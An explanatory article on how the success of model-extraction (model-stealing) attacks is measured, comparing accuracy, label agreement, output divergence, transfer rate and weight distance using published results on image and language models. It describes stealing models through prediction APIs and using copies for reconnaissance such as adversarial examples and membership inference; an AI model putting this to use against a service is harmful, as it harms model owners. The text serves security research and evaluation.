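# How the success of model extraction is measured

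## What is compared when a copied model is judged

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack that copies a machine-learning model using only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. Companies that spend heavily on training a model often keep it on their own servers and charge for each prediction. With a good enough copy, an attacker can stop paying or can freely study a system that its owner meant to keep closed. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated such attacks on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, targeting models trained in their own accounts rather than other people's. For *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 were on image classifiers, and no single measure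 of success appeared in all 47.

Five measures are in common use. Test accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the copy gives the true label. Label agreement is the share for which it gives the same label as the original. Output divergence measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are. Transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) made using the copy that also fool the original. Parameter distance measures the difference between the two models' weights. These measures can rank the same copies in different orders because they compare different things.

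### Victim, query and copy

The model under attack is the victim, and the model the attacker ends up with is the copy. Papers also call the victim the target or the oracle, and the copy a substitute, surrogate, stolen or extracted model. The names for the measures are more likely to mislead. Most papers call label agreement "fidelity", but *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also found it called "similarity", "approximation accuracy" and "extraction accuracy". A reader could easily mistake the last term, which comes from Tramèr and colleagues, for test accuracy, but it involves no true labels.

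A query is one exchange in which the attacker sends the victim model an input and receives an output, without seeing the model's weights. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *query access* as the capability to issue queries to a trained model "and obtain predictions or generations".

Classifiers differ in how much detail they return in reply to a query. A classifier that sorts inputs into K classes first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into K probabilities that sum to one, called a probability vector. It does this by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini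 and colleagues, 2019) lists five possible replies, from least to most detailed: the label alone, the label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Tramèr and colleagues reviewed five commercial services and platforms in 2016 and found that all but one returned confidence scores along with the label.

An evaluator may have more access to the victim model than the attacker does. A researcher who trained the victim for an experiment can compare the two models' full probability vectors, or even their weights, even if the attack being tested used only labels. A real attacker has only the victim's replies to queries, and must send another query for each new input on which they compare the copy with the victim.

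### The general form of a measure

Write f for the victim and g for the copy. Almost every measure of behaviour then has the same shape:

score = aggregate, over inputs x drawn from D, of S(f(x), g(x))

Here D is the evaluation distribution, from which the test inputs are drawn. S scores one pair of outputs, and the aggregate combines many such scores into one figure. Tramèr and colleagues used this form in 2016, averaging a distance between the two outputs once over a test set and once over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks for any purpose, similarly defines functional similarity measures as functions that take two models' outputs on the same inputs and return a number. Because that definition takes the inputs as given, it is easy to forget that someone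 chose them.

The function S used to compare the two models' outputs determines which differences count. Suppose the victim gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the copy gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both models answer "cat", so a score that compares labels shows no difference. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability vectors, is 0.3. If the victim instead gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the copy 0.49 and 0.51, the labels differ but the total variation distance is only 0.02. Both scores are valid ways to compare the models. Comparing logits can also give a different result from comparing probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

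D determines the inputs on which the copy and the victim are compared. It is usually a held-out test set that resembles the victim's training data, but some papers use uniformly random or adversarial inputs, on which agreement can be much lower. An agreement figure is therefore incomplete unless D is also reported.

The aggregate is usually an average, which can hide rare failures. A copy that differs from its victim on one input in ten thousand has an average agreement of 99.99%, but its worst case is still a mismatch. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) covers both the typical and the worst case in one definition. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − δ of that set. If δ is zero, ε bounds the error on every input in the set; otherwise, the error may exceed ε on some inputs. *Algebraic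 Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) adopts the strict version, with δ at zero, for attacks on victims that return only a label.

Three of the five common measures differ from the general form. Test accuracy compares the copy's output with the true label y instead of the victim's output f(x), so it can be computed without the victim. For the transfer rate, the test inputs depend on the copy. The evaluator alters each input until the copy changes its answer, then checks whether the victim's answer changes too. Two copies of the same victim are therefore tested on different inputs. Parameter distance compares the models' weights directly and uses no inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction*, for instance, reports the largest absolute difference between any weight of the victim and the corresponding weight of the copy.

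### Three goals for an attacker

Jagielski and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, and most later work has kept their scheme. The strictest goal is a copy whose architecture and weights are identical to the victim's, which they rule out because an attacker cannot recover such a copy through queries for many networks. In a ReLU network, for example, each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias that feed one neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Many different sets of weights thus produce the same behaviour, and someone who sees only that behaviour cannot tell which set the victim has. The remaining three goals are attainable, and are listed here from the most to the least demanding.

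- **Functional equivalence**: g(x) = f(x) for every x in the input space.
- **Fidelity** on a chosen distribution D: make Pr[S(g(x), f(x))] as large as possible for x drawn from D. Jagielski and colleagues use only label agreement here, so S holds when both models have the same top label.
- **Task accuracy**: make Pr[top label of g(x) = y] as large as possible, for pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label drawn from the task the victim was built for.

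A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution and under every sensible S, so functional equivalence is hard to achieve, and hard to check even with both models' weights. Fidelity on one distribution is a much weaker goal, because natural data cover only a small part of the input space. Task accuracy is the easiest of the three goals, since the copy need not reproduce the victim's mistakes.

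Which goal matters depends on what the copy is for. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and has no use for its errors, so test accuracy is the right measure. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs fidelity, because the copy has to stand in for a particular victim model while the attacker prepares a second attack on that model.

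Reconnaissance takes several forms. An attacker who wants adversarial examples can craft them on the copy, whose weights are visible, and then send them to the victim. This attack depends on whether the models agree on altered inputs, so the transfer rate, or agreement on a perturbed distribution, is a better measure than agreement on ordinary test data. An attacker can also use membership inference to find out whether a given record was in the victim's training data. For this purpose the natural distribution, including outliers, is the right D. But Jagielski and colleagues also observe that membership inference works better when the copy closely reproduces the victim's confidence, which label agreement does not measure. Output divergence is a better measure here, although their experiments do not include it. An attacker who hopes to inspect the victim's internal representations, to see what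 the network has learned beyond its task, has reason to want full functional equivalence.

### Ten inputs and three copies

A small invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A victim model labels ten test images, each of a cat or a dog, and gets only the last two wrong. Copy A gives the same label as the victim on every image. Copy B labels all ten correctly. Copy C labels eight correctly, like the victim, but gets the first two wrong.

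| Model | Images 1–2 | Images 3–8 | Images 9–10 | Test accuracy | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Copy A | right | right | wrong | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | right | right | right | 100% | 80% |
| Copy C | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |

A thief would take copy B, but someone planning to exploit the victim's errors would take copy A, because copy B does not show where those errors are. Copy C has the same accuracy as the victim but is the worst imitation of the three. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber warn that two models can reach the same average accuracy by coincidence while their predictions on single inputs differ. A functionally equivalent copy would be right on exactly eight images, like the victim, so a copy that is more accurate than its victim on a test set cannot be equivalent to it.

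Copy A's perfect score covers only ten images, and the copy might label an eleventh differently from its victim. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this limit with straight lines drawn through a scatter of points. One line is the victim's decision boundary. A second runs at a slightly different angle but divides the points in the same way, so its fidelity on those points is perfect. The two lines would classify a new point differently if it fell in the gap between them.

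Accuracy and similarity to the victim can also diverge in real attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks on language models at 1,000 queries each. The attack whose copy produced text most similar to the victim's did not have the highest task accuracy, and Model Leeching had near-best accuracy but the lowest similarity. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its predictions, also treats accuracy and agreement as separate objectives. It adds the number of queries as a third, though this measures how much access the attack used rather than how good the copy is.

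### What each measure requires

The measures also differ in who can compute them. An attacker can estimate label agreement on any inputs, because the victim model supplies the reference labels. Test accuracy requires true labels, which may be expensive to collect. An attacker cannot compute parameter distance, because it requires the victim's weights. Even a researcher who has both models' weights must first align them. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes that step as putting the neurons in the same order and adjusting the scale of their weights.

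The table below lists what each measure takes as input and the value a functionally equivalent copy would receive. The range of output divergence depends on the distance chosen. Total variation cannot exceed 1, while Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common choice, grows without limit as the copy's probability approaches zero for a class to which the victim assigns a high probability.

| Measure | What it takes to compute | Range | Value for an equivalent copy |
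|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Inputs with true labels; the copy's labels | 0 to 1 | The victim's own accuracy |
| Label agreement | Inputs, labelled or not; the top label from both models | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Output divergence | Inputs, labelled or not; probability vectors from both models | 0 to 1 (total variation); 0 to infinity (KL) | 0 |
| Transfer rate | Starting inputs; a method for altering them and a limit on the alteration; usually the copy's weights; the victim's labels | 0 to 1 | 1 |
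| Parameter distance | The weights of both models, with matching architectures and after alignment; no inputs | 0 to infinity | 0, if the alignment accounts for every equivalent arrangement |

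## Test accuracy and what the victim contributed to it

Test accuracy, the measure that matters to a thief, is the share of labelled inputs that the copy gets right. For tasks with hundreds of classes, researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five most probable classes. A model's top-5 accuracy is never lower than its ordinary (top-1) accuracy, and is often much higher.

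A copy with 75% accuracy may be excellent or nearly worthless. A reader needs the victim's accuracy to see how far the copy falls short, and the accuracy the attacker could have reached without the victim to see what the attack achieved.

### Ratio and gap

Relative accuracy is a copy's accuracy divided by its victim's, and the gap is the victim's accuracy minus the copy's, in percentage points. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports relative accuracy as a multiple, so 0.96× means 96% of the victim's accuracy. The paper's four victims classify general objects (Caltech256, 256 classes), bird species (CUBS200, 200 classes), indoor scenes (Indoor67, 67 classes) and stages of diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5, five classes). The copies learned from the victims' probability vectors. In one setting, the attacker queried the victim with 60,000 random images from ImageNet, a public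 collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In another, used for reference, the attacker queried the victim with its own training images.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy made with ImageNet images | Copy made with the victim's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96×) | 82.6% (1.05×) |
| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89×) | 70.3% (0.92×) |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89×) | 74.4% (0.99×) |
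| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82×) | 54.3% (0.93×) |

Relative accuracy and the accuracy gap can rank copies differently. The Diabetic5 copy made with ImageNet images is 10.4 points below its victim. A CUBS200 copy made with images from OpenImages reached 65.6%, which is 10.9 points below its victim. The Diabetic5 copy has the smaller gap but also the lower relative accuracy, at 0.82× compared with 0.86×.

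Relative accuracy also doesn't correct for guessing. The Diabetic5 test set has 200 images for each of the five stages, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 20%, or 0.34× the victim's accuracy. On Caltech256, such a model scores less than 0.01× the victim's accuracy. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing lowers the Diabetic5 copy's relative accuracy from 0.82× to 0.73× and leaves the Caltech256 copy's at 0.96×. Dividing by the victim's accuracy therefore removes only part of the difference between tasks, and even less of the difference between papers that attack different victims.

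The ratio can exceed one, as it does for the Caltech256 copy, which reaches 82.6% accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of training on probabilities, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

Neither figure shows where the copy's accuracy came from. All of these copies began as networks already trained on ImageNet, so they could recognise a good deal before the first query. This pre-training can determine whether an attack works. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli and colleagues found that the Knockoff Nets attack performed well provided that both victim and copy used pre-trained networks.

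### A model that never queried the victim

Measuring how much the victim contributed to the copy's test accuracy requires a baseline, which is often missing. The baseline is the accuracy of a model that the attacker could train from their own data and resources, without any answers from the victim. The victim's contribution is the copy's accuracy minus this baseline.

victim's contribution = accuracy(copy) − accuracy(baseline)

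The subtraction is fair only if the two models share everything else, including architecture, starting weights, training inputs and training method. If the copy starts from a pre-trained network and the baseline from random weights, the difference includes the effect of pre-training as well as the victim's contribution.

The baseline needs labels, so the victim's measured contribution depends on whether the evaluator assumes the attacker can get them without the victim. If the attacker has only unlabelled images and cannot label them, the best baseline is guessing, and nearly all of the copy's accuracy counts as the victim's contribution. Orekondy and colleagues mark the guessing rate in their plots, which fits their assumption that the attacker does not know what the victim's classes mean. If the attacker can label the images or pay someone to do it, the baseline is much stronger, and the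 victim's contribution may be close to zero.

The word "baseline" needs checking in each paper, because it often means something else. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025), the "baseline accuracy" is the victim's own. One copy reaches about 88.16% on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, after 5,000 queries, while the victim reaches around 92%. These figures show the gap between the copy and the victim, but not how accurate a model trained on 5,000 true labels would have been. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses "baseline attacker" for someone who does query the victim, but only with images from the victim's training set.

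### One billion images against ImageNet's own labels

In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues compared extracted copies with models trained on true labels. The victim was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on one billion Instagram images that the attacker could not obtain. The victim scored 84.2% top-1 and 97.2% top-5 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker had ImageNet's public training images, ignored their labels, and queried the victim with either all of them (about 1.3 million) or a tenth. The attacker then trained copies with two different architectures to match the victim's answers. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same architectures on the same images with ImageNet's own labels. They counted the attack as a success only if the copy beat this baseline.

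| Architecture | Share of ImageNet images | Top-5 accuracy with ImageNet's labels | Top-5 accuracy with the victim's answers | Victim's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 0.85 points |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 1.31 points |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 0.55 points |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 0.56 points |

When trained with all the images, the smaller copy reaches 0.96× the victim's top-5 accuracy, but the baseline, which never queried the victim, reaches 0.95×. The copy's ratio alone would therefore overstate how much it gained from the victim's training on a billion images. Using the victim's answers raised accuracy by 0.55 points, about 12% of the 4.75-point gap between the baseline and the victim. Switching from the smaller architecture to the larger one, still without the victim, raised it by 1.25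 points, more than twice as much.

Label agreement needs the same correction, because two competent models of the same task are both usually right and so agree on most inputs. By the paper's top-5 measure, the smaller model trained on ImageNet's labels agrees with the victim at 93.93%, although it never received an answer from the victim. The copy trained on the victim's answers agrees at 94.64%.

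Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless regard the gains as significant, because the task has 1,000 classes and the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet had been rising by only about one point a year. The direction of the effect is also consistent, with training on the victim's answers beating training on the dataset's labels in all four rows. The size is less certain because the table has one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, which matters when the effect is half a point. In their discussion, the researchers give the gains with a tenth of the data as 1.0 and 1.9 points, more than the 0.85 and 1.31 in the top-5 table. They do not specify which accuracy they mean, so these may be top-1 gains.

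Unlabelled images can also improve the copy, and their effect can be measured separately from the victim's. An attacker who has queried only a tenth of ImageNet can still train on the other nine tenths. Jagielski and colleagues did this by having the network also predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no labels. For the larger architecture, this raised the baseline from 83.50% to 85.10%, a gain of 1.60 points without any queries. The victim's answers alone had added 1.31 points. With both, the copy reached 86.17%, so the victim's answers added 1.07 points to the improved baseline.

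The researchers also report a plain accuracy of 64.5% for their best copy in this comparison, against 62.5% for the baseline with the rotation task and 61.2% without it. If these are top-1 figures, as their size suggests, even the best copy was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its victim.

### SVHN and CIFAR-10

Unlabelled data had a much larger effect in the same researchers' experiments on two sets of small colour images, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The victims' test accuracy was 97.36% on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had the victim's whole training set without its labels (73,257 images for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) but could query the victim on only a small part of it.

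Plain training used only the queried images. The alternative was MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled data together. One of its techniques is to guess labels for the unlabelled images and train on the guesses.

| Dataset | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
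| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

With 250 queries, MixMatch raised test accuracy over plain training by 16.57 points on SVHN and 34.63 on CIFAR-10. Both methods had the same number of answers from the victim, so the gain comes from the unlabelled images and MixMatch's use of them. On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries also did better than plain training with 4,000.

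The experiment does not show how much the victim contributed, because every row uses the victim's answers. Measuring that would require running MixMatch on 250 true labels. MixMatch works with labels from any source, and someone could label 250 house numbers by hand in an afternoon. The result "95.82% accuracy with 250 queries" is correct, but it mostly reflects how well semi-supervised learning does on SVHN when the learner has all the training images.

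### The argument of *Beyond Labeling Oracles*

Shafran and colleagues generalize this doubt. They argue that an attacker who already has good in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as the victim's training set, gets little from the victim except labels, and that those labels are often available elsewhere.

1. Stealing a model for its accuracy makes sense only if it costs less than building one. The builder pays n(p + c), where n is the number of examples, p the price of labelling one and c the cost of collecting one. The attacker's bill has the same form, with the attacker's own number of queries, price per query and collection cost.

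2. An attacker with no suitable data needs an enormous number of queries. Data-free model extraction (DFME), an attack that invents its own query images, takes 20 million against a CIFAR-10 victim. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400 at Amazon's rate of $0.04 each. The attack therefore saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012.

3. Queries from unrelated data are cheaper to collect, but they help only if the victim's behaviour on them reveals its behaviour on the task. Take a victim whose decision boundary is one straight line through the origin. Two points anywhere on the boundary are enough to find its slope. If the boundary bends outside the region that matters, the attacker has more parameters to estimate, and cannot tell which of them are relevant without knowing where that region lies.

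4. The more in-distribution data an attacker has, the less unrelated queries add. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the victim's training data improved by up to 50% by adding them. With half the training data, the improvement was at most 1.4%.

5. On in-distribution data, the victim's answers teach a model no more than the true labels do. Shafran and colleagues trained models on the same images with the victim's full probability vectors, with its top labels alone, and with the true labels. The three reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another. With 30% of the training data, they also learned at about the same speed.

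Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim serves only as a "labeling oracle", and that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's.

The fifth step directly measures the victim's contribution, which affects how the other accuracies in the paper should be interpreted. An attacker who queried the CIFAR-10 victim with half of the victim's training data obtained a copy with 92.09% accuracy, 0.96 times the victim's 95.54%. But training on the same images with their true labels would have produced a model about as accurate.

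Results from another group, in Knockoff Nets, provide a rough check. When the attacker queries the victim's own training images, the victim is close to a true-label baseline, because it learned from the same images with their true labels and has the same architecture and pre-trained start as the copy. By this comparison, training on the victim's answers instead of true labels raised accuracy by 3.8 points on Caltech256, but lowered it by 0.5 points on Indoor67, 3.8 on Diabetic5 and 6.2 on CUBS200. The training settings may have differed, so small differences mean little.

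The evidence for the third step is weaker. To test it, Shafran and colleagues modified the victim so that it gave false but plausible answers whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Copies that relied on unrelated queries then did much worse, sometimes worse than copies made without those queries. But the modification also reduced the victim's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.5% to 91.4% at a confidence threshold of 75% and to 60.4% at a threshold of 95%. At the stricter settings, some of the drop in the copies' accuracy may therefore come from false answers to ordinary images. The effect was also weaker for some of the language queries, because even unrelated text shares many common words with the task. Against ordinary, unmodified victims, unrelated queries did help attackers who had little data.

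### When the victim does add something

Labels can be expensive. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of medical data, where the victim may be the cheapest source of labels. The victim's contribution is then better measured in money than in accuracy, by estimating how many purchased labels the baseline would need to match the copy and what they would cost. At $0.04 each, the 250 labels in the SVHN experiment cost $10. Retinal photographs like those in Diabetic5 need a trained grader, so the same number of labels would cost far more. Even if training on the victim's outputs gives no better a copy than training on true labels, the victim may still save a thief most of the cost of a medical model.

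An attacker may also have little data. Shafran and colleagues compared full probability vectors with top labels for attackers who padded a small stock of real CIFAR-10 images with random ones. With 1% of the training data, using probabilities instead of labels raised the copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10%, it raised accuracy only from 81.31% to 82.56%. Both copies in each pair used the victim, so the difference measures only what probabilities add to labels, not the victim's whole contribution. The results still show that the fifth step depends on the attacker having a reasonable amount of data.

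A third reply concerns the strength of the victim. The CIFAR-10 victim in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* was trained on the same labels that its answers were later compared with, so its answers could add little to what the labels already contained. Shafran and colleagues also tried a larger and a smaller victim and found that size hardly mattered. But the three victims scored between 93.72% and 95.54%, too close together to show what effect a much more accurate one would have.

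The ImageNet experiment does have a victim with outside knowledge, and copies trained on its answers were more accurate than copies trained on human labels in every comparison. This supports the reply, though the gain of 0.55 to 1.31 points is small given that the victim was trained on a billion images. The amount of data the attacker had mattered far more, since going from a tenth of ImageNet to all of it raised the smaller baseline by more than ten points. A strong victim can make a copy more accurate than the attacker's data alone would, but in this experiment it did not make up for a lack of data.

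More recent work also links the victim's quality to the copy's. Oliynyk (2025) finds in *Attackers Can Do Better* that better-performing victims allow copies with higher label agreement. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, the most accurate FashionMNIST victim produced the most accurate copy. This correlation does not establish what the victim contributed, because a more accurate victim labels more of the attacker's images correctly, which brings the copy closer to the accuracy that true labels would have given. A comparison with a copy trained on the true labels is needed to show whether the victim passed on anything more.

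*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) divides each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. The attacker's data therefore comes from the victim's own dataset, which is the favourable situation that Shafran and colleagues describe. On three census tasks, the copies made with the Knockoff Nets attack agreed with their victims on more than 91% of inputs. A model trained on the true labels of the attacker's 20% might agree with the victim nearly as often, and the agreement figure alone is not enough to rule this out.

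## Label agreement between copy and victim

Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim have the same top label. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe it in *PRADA*, a paper on detecting extraction attacks, as the copy's accuracy when the victim's predictions serve as the ground truth. Measuring it therefore requires no true labels, and the models agree even if both call a lorry a ship. Interpreting the figure does require true labels, because without them we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from both models being right.

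### Limits set by the two accuracies

Let a be the victim's accuracy and b the copy's, on the same test inputs. The victim is wrong on a share 1 − a and the copy on a share 1 − b. Even if they never fail on the same input, both are right on the remaining a + b − 1, and there they must agree. There is a ceiling too, because the models disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, which happens on at least |a − b| of the inputs. Therefore:

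a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If a + b is below 1, the lower limit is zero. Klabunde and colleagues give the same limits in terms of disagreement, which is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum.

Where a pair falls between these limits depends on how far their errors coincide. A useful reference point is a pair whose errors are independent, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Such a pair agrees when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong label:

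expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

For two equally accurate models and ten classes, this gives:

| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 37.8% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 81.1% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.3% | 100% |

An agreement of 90% is thus strong evidence of similarity between two models at 60%, and almost none between two models at 95%.

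This arithmetic also affects comparisons between victims. In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a victim's extraction risk as the highest label agreement an attack can reach. Across 16 architectures and five datasets, they find that more accurate victims are at greater risk. Some such correlation would appear even if copies repeated their victims' errors no more often than chance. If copies are about as accurate as their victims, increasing accuracy from 80% to 95% raises the expected agreement by 26 points.

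### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected score measures how much of the possible agreement beyond the expected level a pair of models achieves:

corrected score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An agreement score corrected for the expected level of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the expected level and negative for anything lower. It uses the formula of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to compare two human raters' judgements. Several measures share this formula but define "expected" differently, which changes the result a great deal.

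The usual form of Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each model uses each label. If two models each use ten labels equally often, they would agree on 10% of inputs by chance. This form corrects for blind guessing, but not for agreement that arises because both models are good at the task.

Error consistency takes accuracy into account. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with people. They mark every answer right or wrong, and count two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies a and b and make errors independently, their expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The drawback for judging copies is that two different wrong labels count as agreement.

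Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this drawback with CAPA, a measure for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. CAPA can use the probabilities the models assign to the options. When only the chosen answers are available, each gets probability 1, and the formula above for independent errors gives the expected level.

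Take two models with 90% accuracy on ten classes that agree on 93.4% of inputs, figures that Jagielski and colleagues report for repeated extractions of a clothing classifier. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/9, or 81.1%. The corrected score is (0.934 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or about 0.65. The other two corrections give different answers for the same pair:

| Correction | Observed | Expected | Corrected score |
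|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa on labels, classes used equally | 93.4% | 10% | 0.93 |
| CAPA, using labels only | 93.4% | 81.1% | 0.65 |
| Error consistency | 93.4% to 100% | 82% | 0.63 to 1 |

The same label agreement can give a range of error consistency scores. The models might fail on exactly the same inputs but often choose different wrong labels, which gives a score of 1, or they might choose the same wrong label whenever both fail, which gives 0.63. If a paper reports "kappa" without naming the version, the figure could be any of these.

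CAPA's assumption that wrong answers spread evenly is unrealistic for images, since a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog more often than for an aeroplane. The assumption has little effect on the score when both models are accurate. If every class had only one plausible wrong answer, the expected agreement in the example would rise from 81.1% to 82%, and the score would fall from 0.65 to 0.63. For two models at 50% accuracy, the same change would raise the expected agreement from 27.8% to 50%.

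The version with probabilities defines observed agreement as the chance that two answers match when each is drawn at random from its model's probabilities. An exact copy of a victim that always gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore has an observed agreement of only 0.52. An evaluator who wants a perfect copy to score 1 should use the labels instead.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a simple model in which one classifier repeats the other's answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently, with the same overall distribution of answers. They prove that kappa then equals the probability of repeating. In the example, a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to repeating 65% of the answers and answering the rest independently, which gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.811, the observed 93.4% agreement. The model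 describes a pattern of agreement and does not establish that copying took place.

This interpretation no longer holds when the two models' accuracies differ. A copy at 80% cannot exceed an error consistency of 0.62 with a victim at 90%, even if it repeats every one of the victim's mistakes, because the accuracy gap alone forces disagreement on at least a tenth of the inputs. Error consistency is zero if exactly one model is perfect and undefined if both are. Klein and colleagues therefore advise reading it alongside both accuracies.

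They also show that the score is noisy. In their simulations with 400 inputs, the 95% confidence interval is at least about 0.2 wide. Dividing by 1 − expected agreement magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of about five in the example. To see how much the score varies, they recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and recomputing the score.

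Correcting agreement for chance can change how real copies rank. The table gives the label version of CAPA for four copies from Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the victims were 95.75% and 97.36% accurate. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and agreement.

| Copy | Test accuracy | Label agreement | Expected agreement | Corrected score |
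|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain training, 250 queries | 53.35% | 53.61% | 51.3% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch, 4,000 queries | 93.29% | 93.99% | 89.4% | 0.44 |
| SVHN, plain training, 4,000 queries | 94.25% | 94.71% | 91.8% | 0.36 |
| SVHN, MixMatch, 250 queries | 95.82% | 96.38% | 93.3% | 0.46 |

The plainly trained SVHN copy agrees with its victim more often than the CIFAR-10 MixMatch copy does, but its corrected score is lower. Most of its advantage in raw agreement comes from SVHN being the easier task.

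### Agreement on the victim's errors

In all four rows, agreement is less than one point above the copy's accuracy. The difference between the two figures has an exact meaning. Both include the inputs that the two models get right. Agreement adds the inputs on which the copy repeats the victim's wrong label, and accuracy adds those on which the copy is right and the victim wrong. So:

agreement − copy's accuracy = victim's errors repeated − victim's errors corrected

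with both terms on the right as shares of all inputs. For the CIFAR-10 MixMatch copy the difference is 0.70 points, and the victim is wrong on 4.25% of inputs. The copy must therefore repeat between 0.70 and 2.48 points' worth of those errors, or roughly 16% to 58% of them. An agreement of 94% leaves open whether the copy reproduces one in six of the victim's mistakes or more than half.

An evaluator with true labels can settle this by measuring how often the copy g agrees with the victim f on the inputs that f gets wrong:

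agreement on errors = Pr[top label of g(x) = top label of f(x), given that f is wrong on x]

Measuring agreement only on the images the victim gets wrong excludes the agreement that comes from both models being right. It also shrinks the sample, since this victim gets only about 425 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images wrong.

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement on errors to detect stolen models. Its method, the Anna Karenina heuristic, is named after Tolstoy's remark that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner takes some inputs that their own model misclassifies and checks whether the suspected model gives them the same wrong labels.

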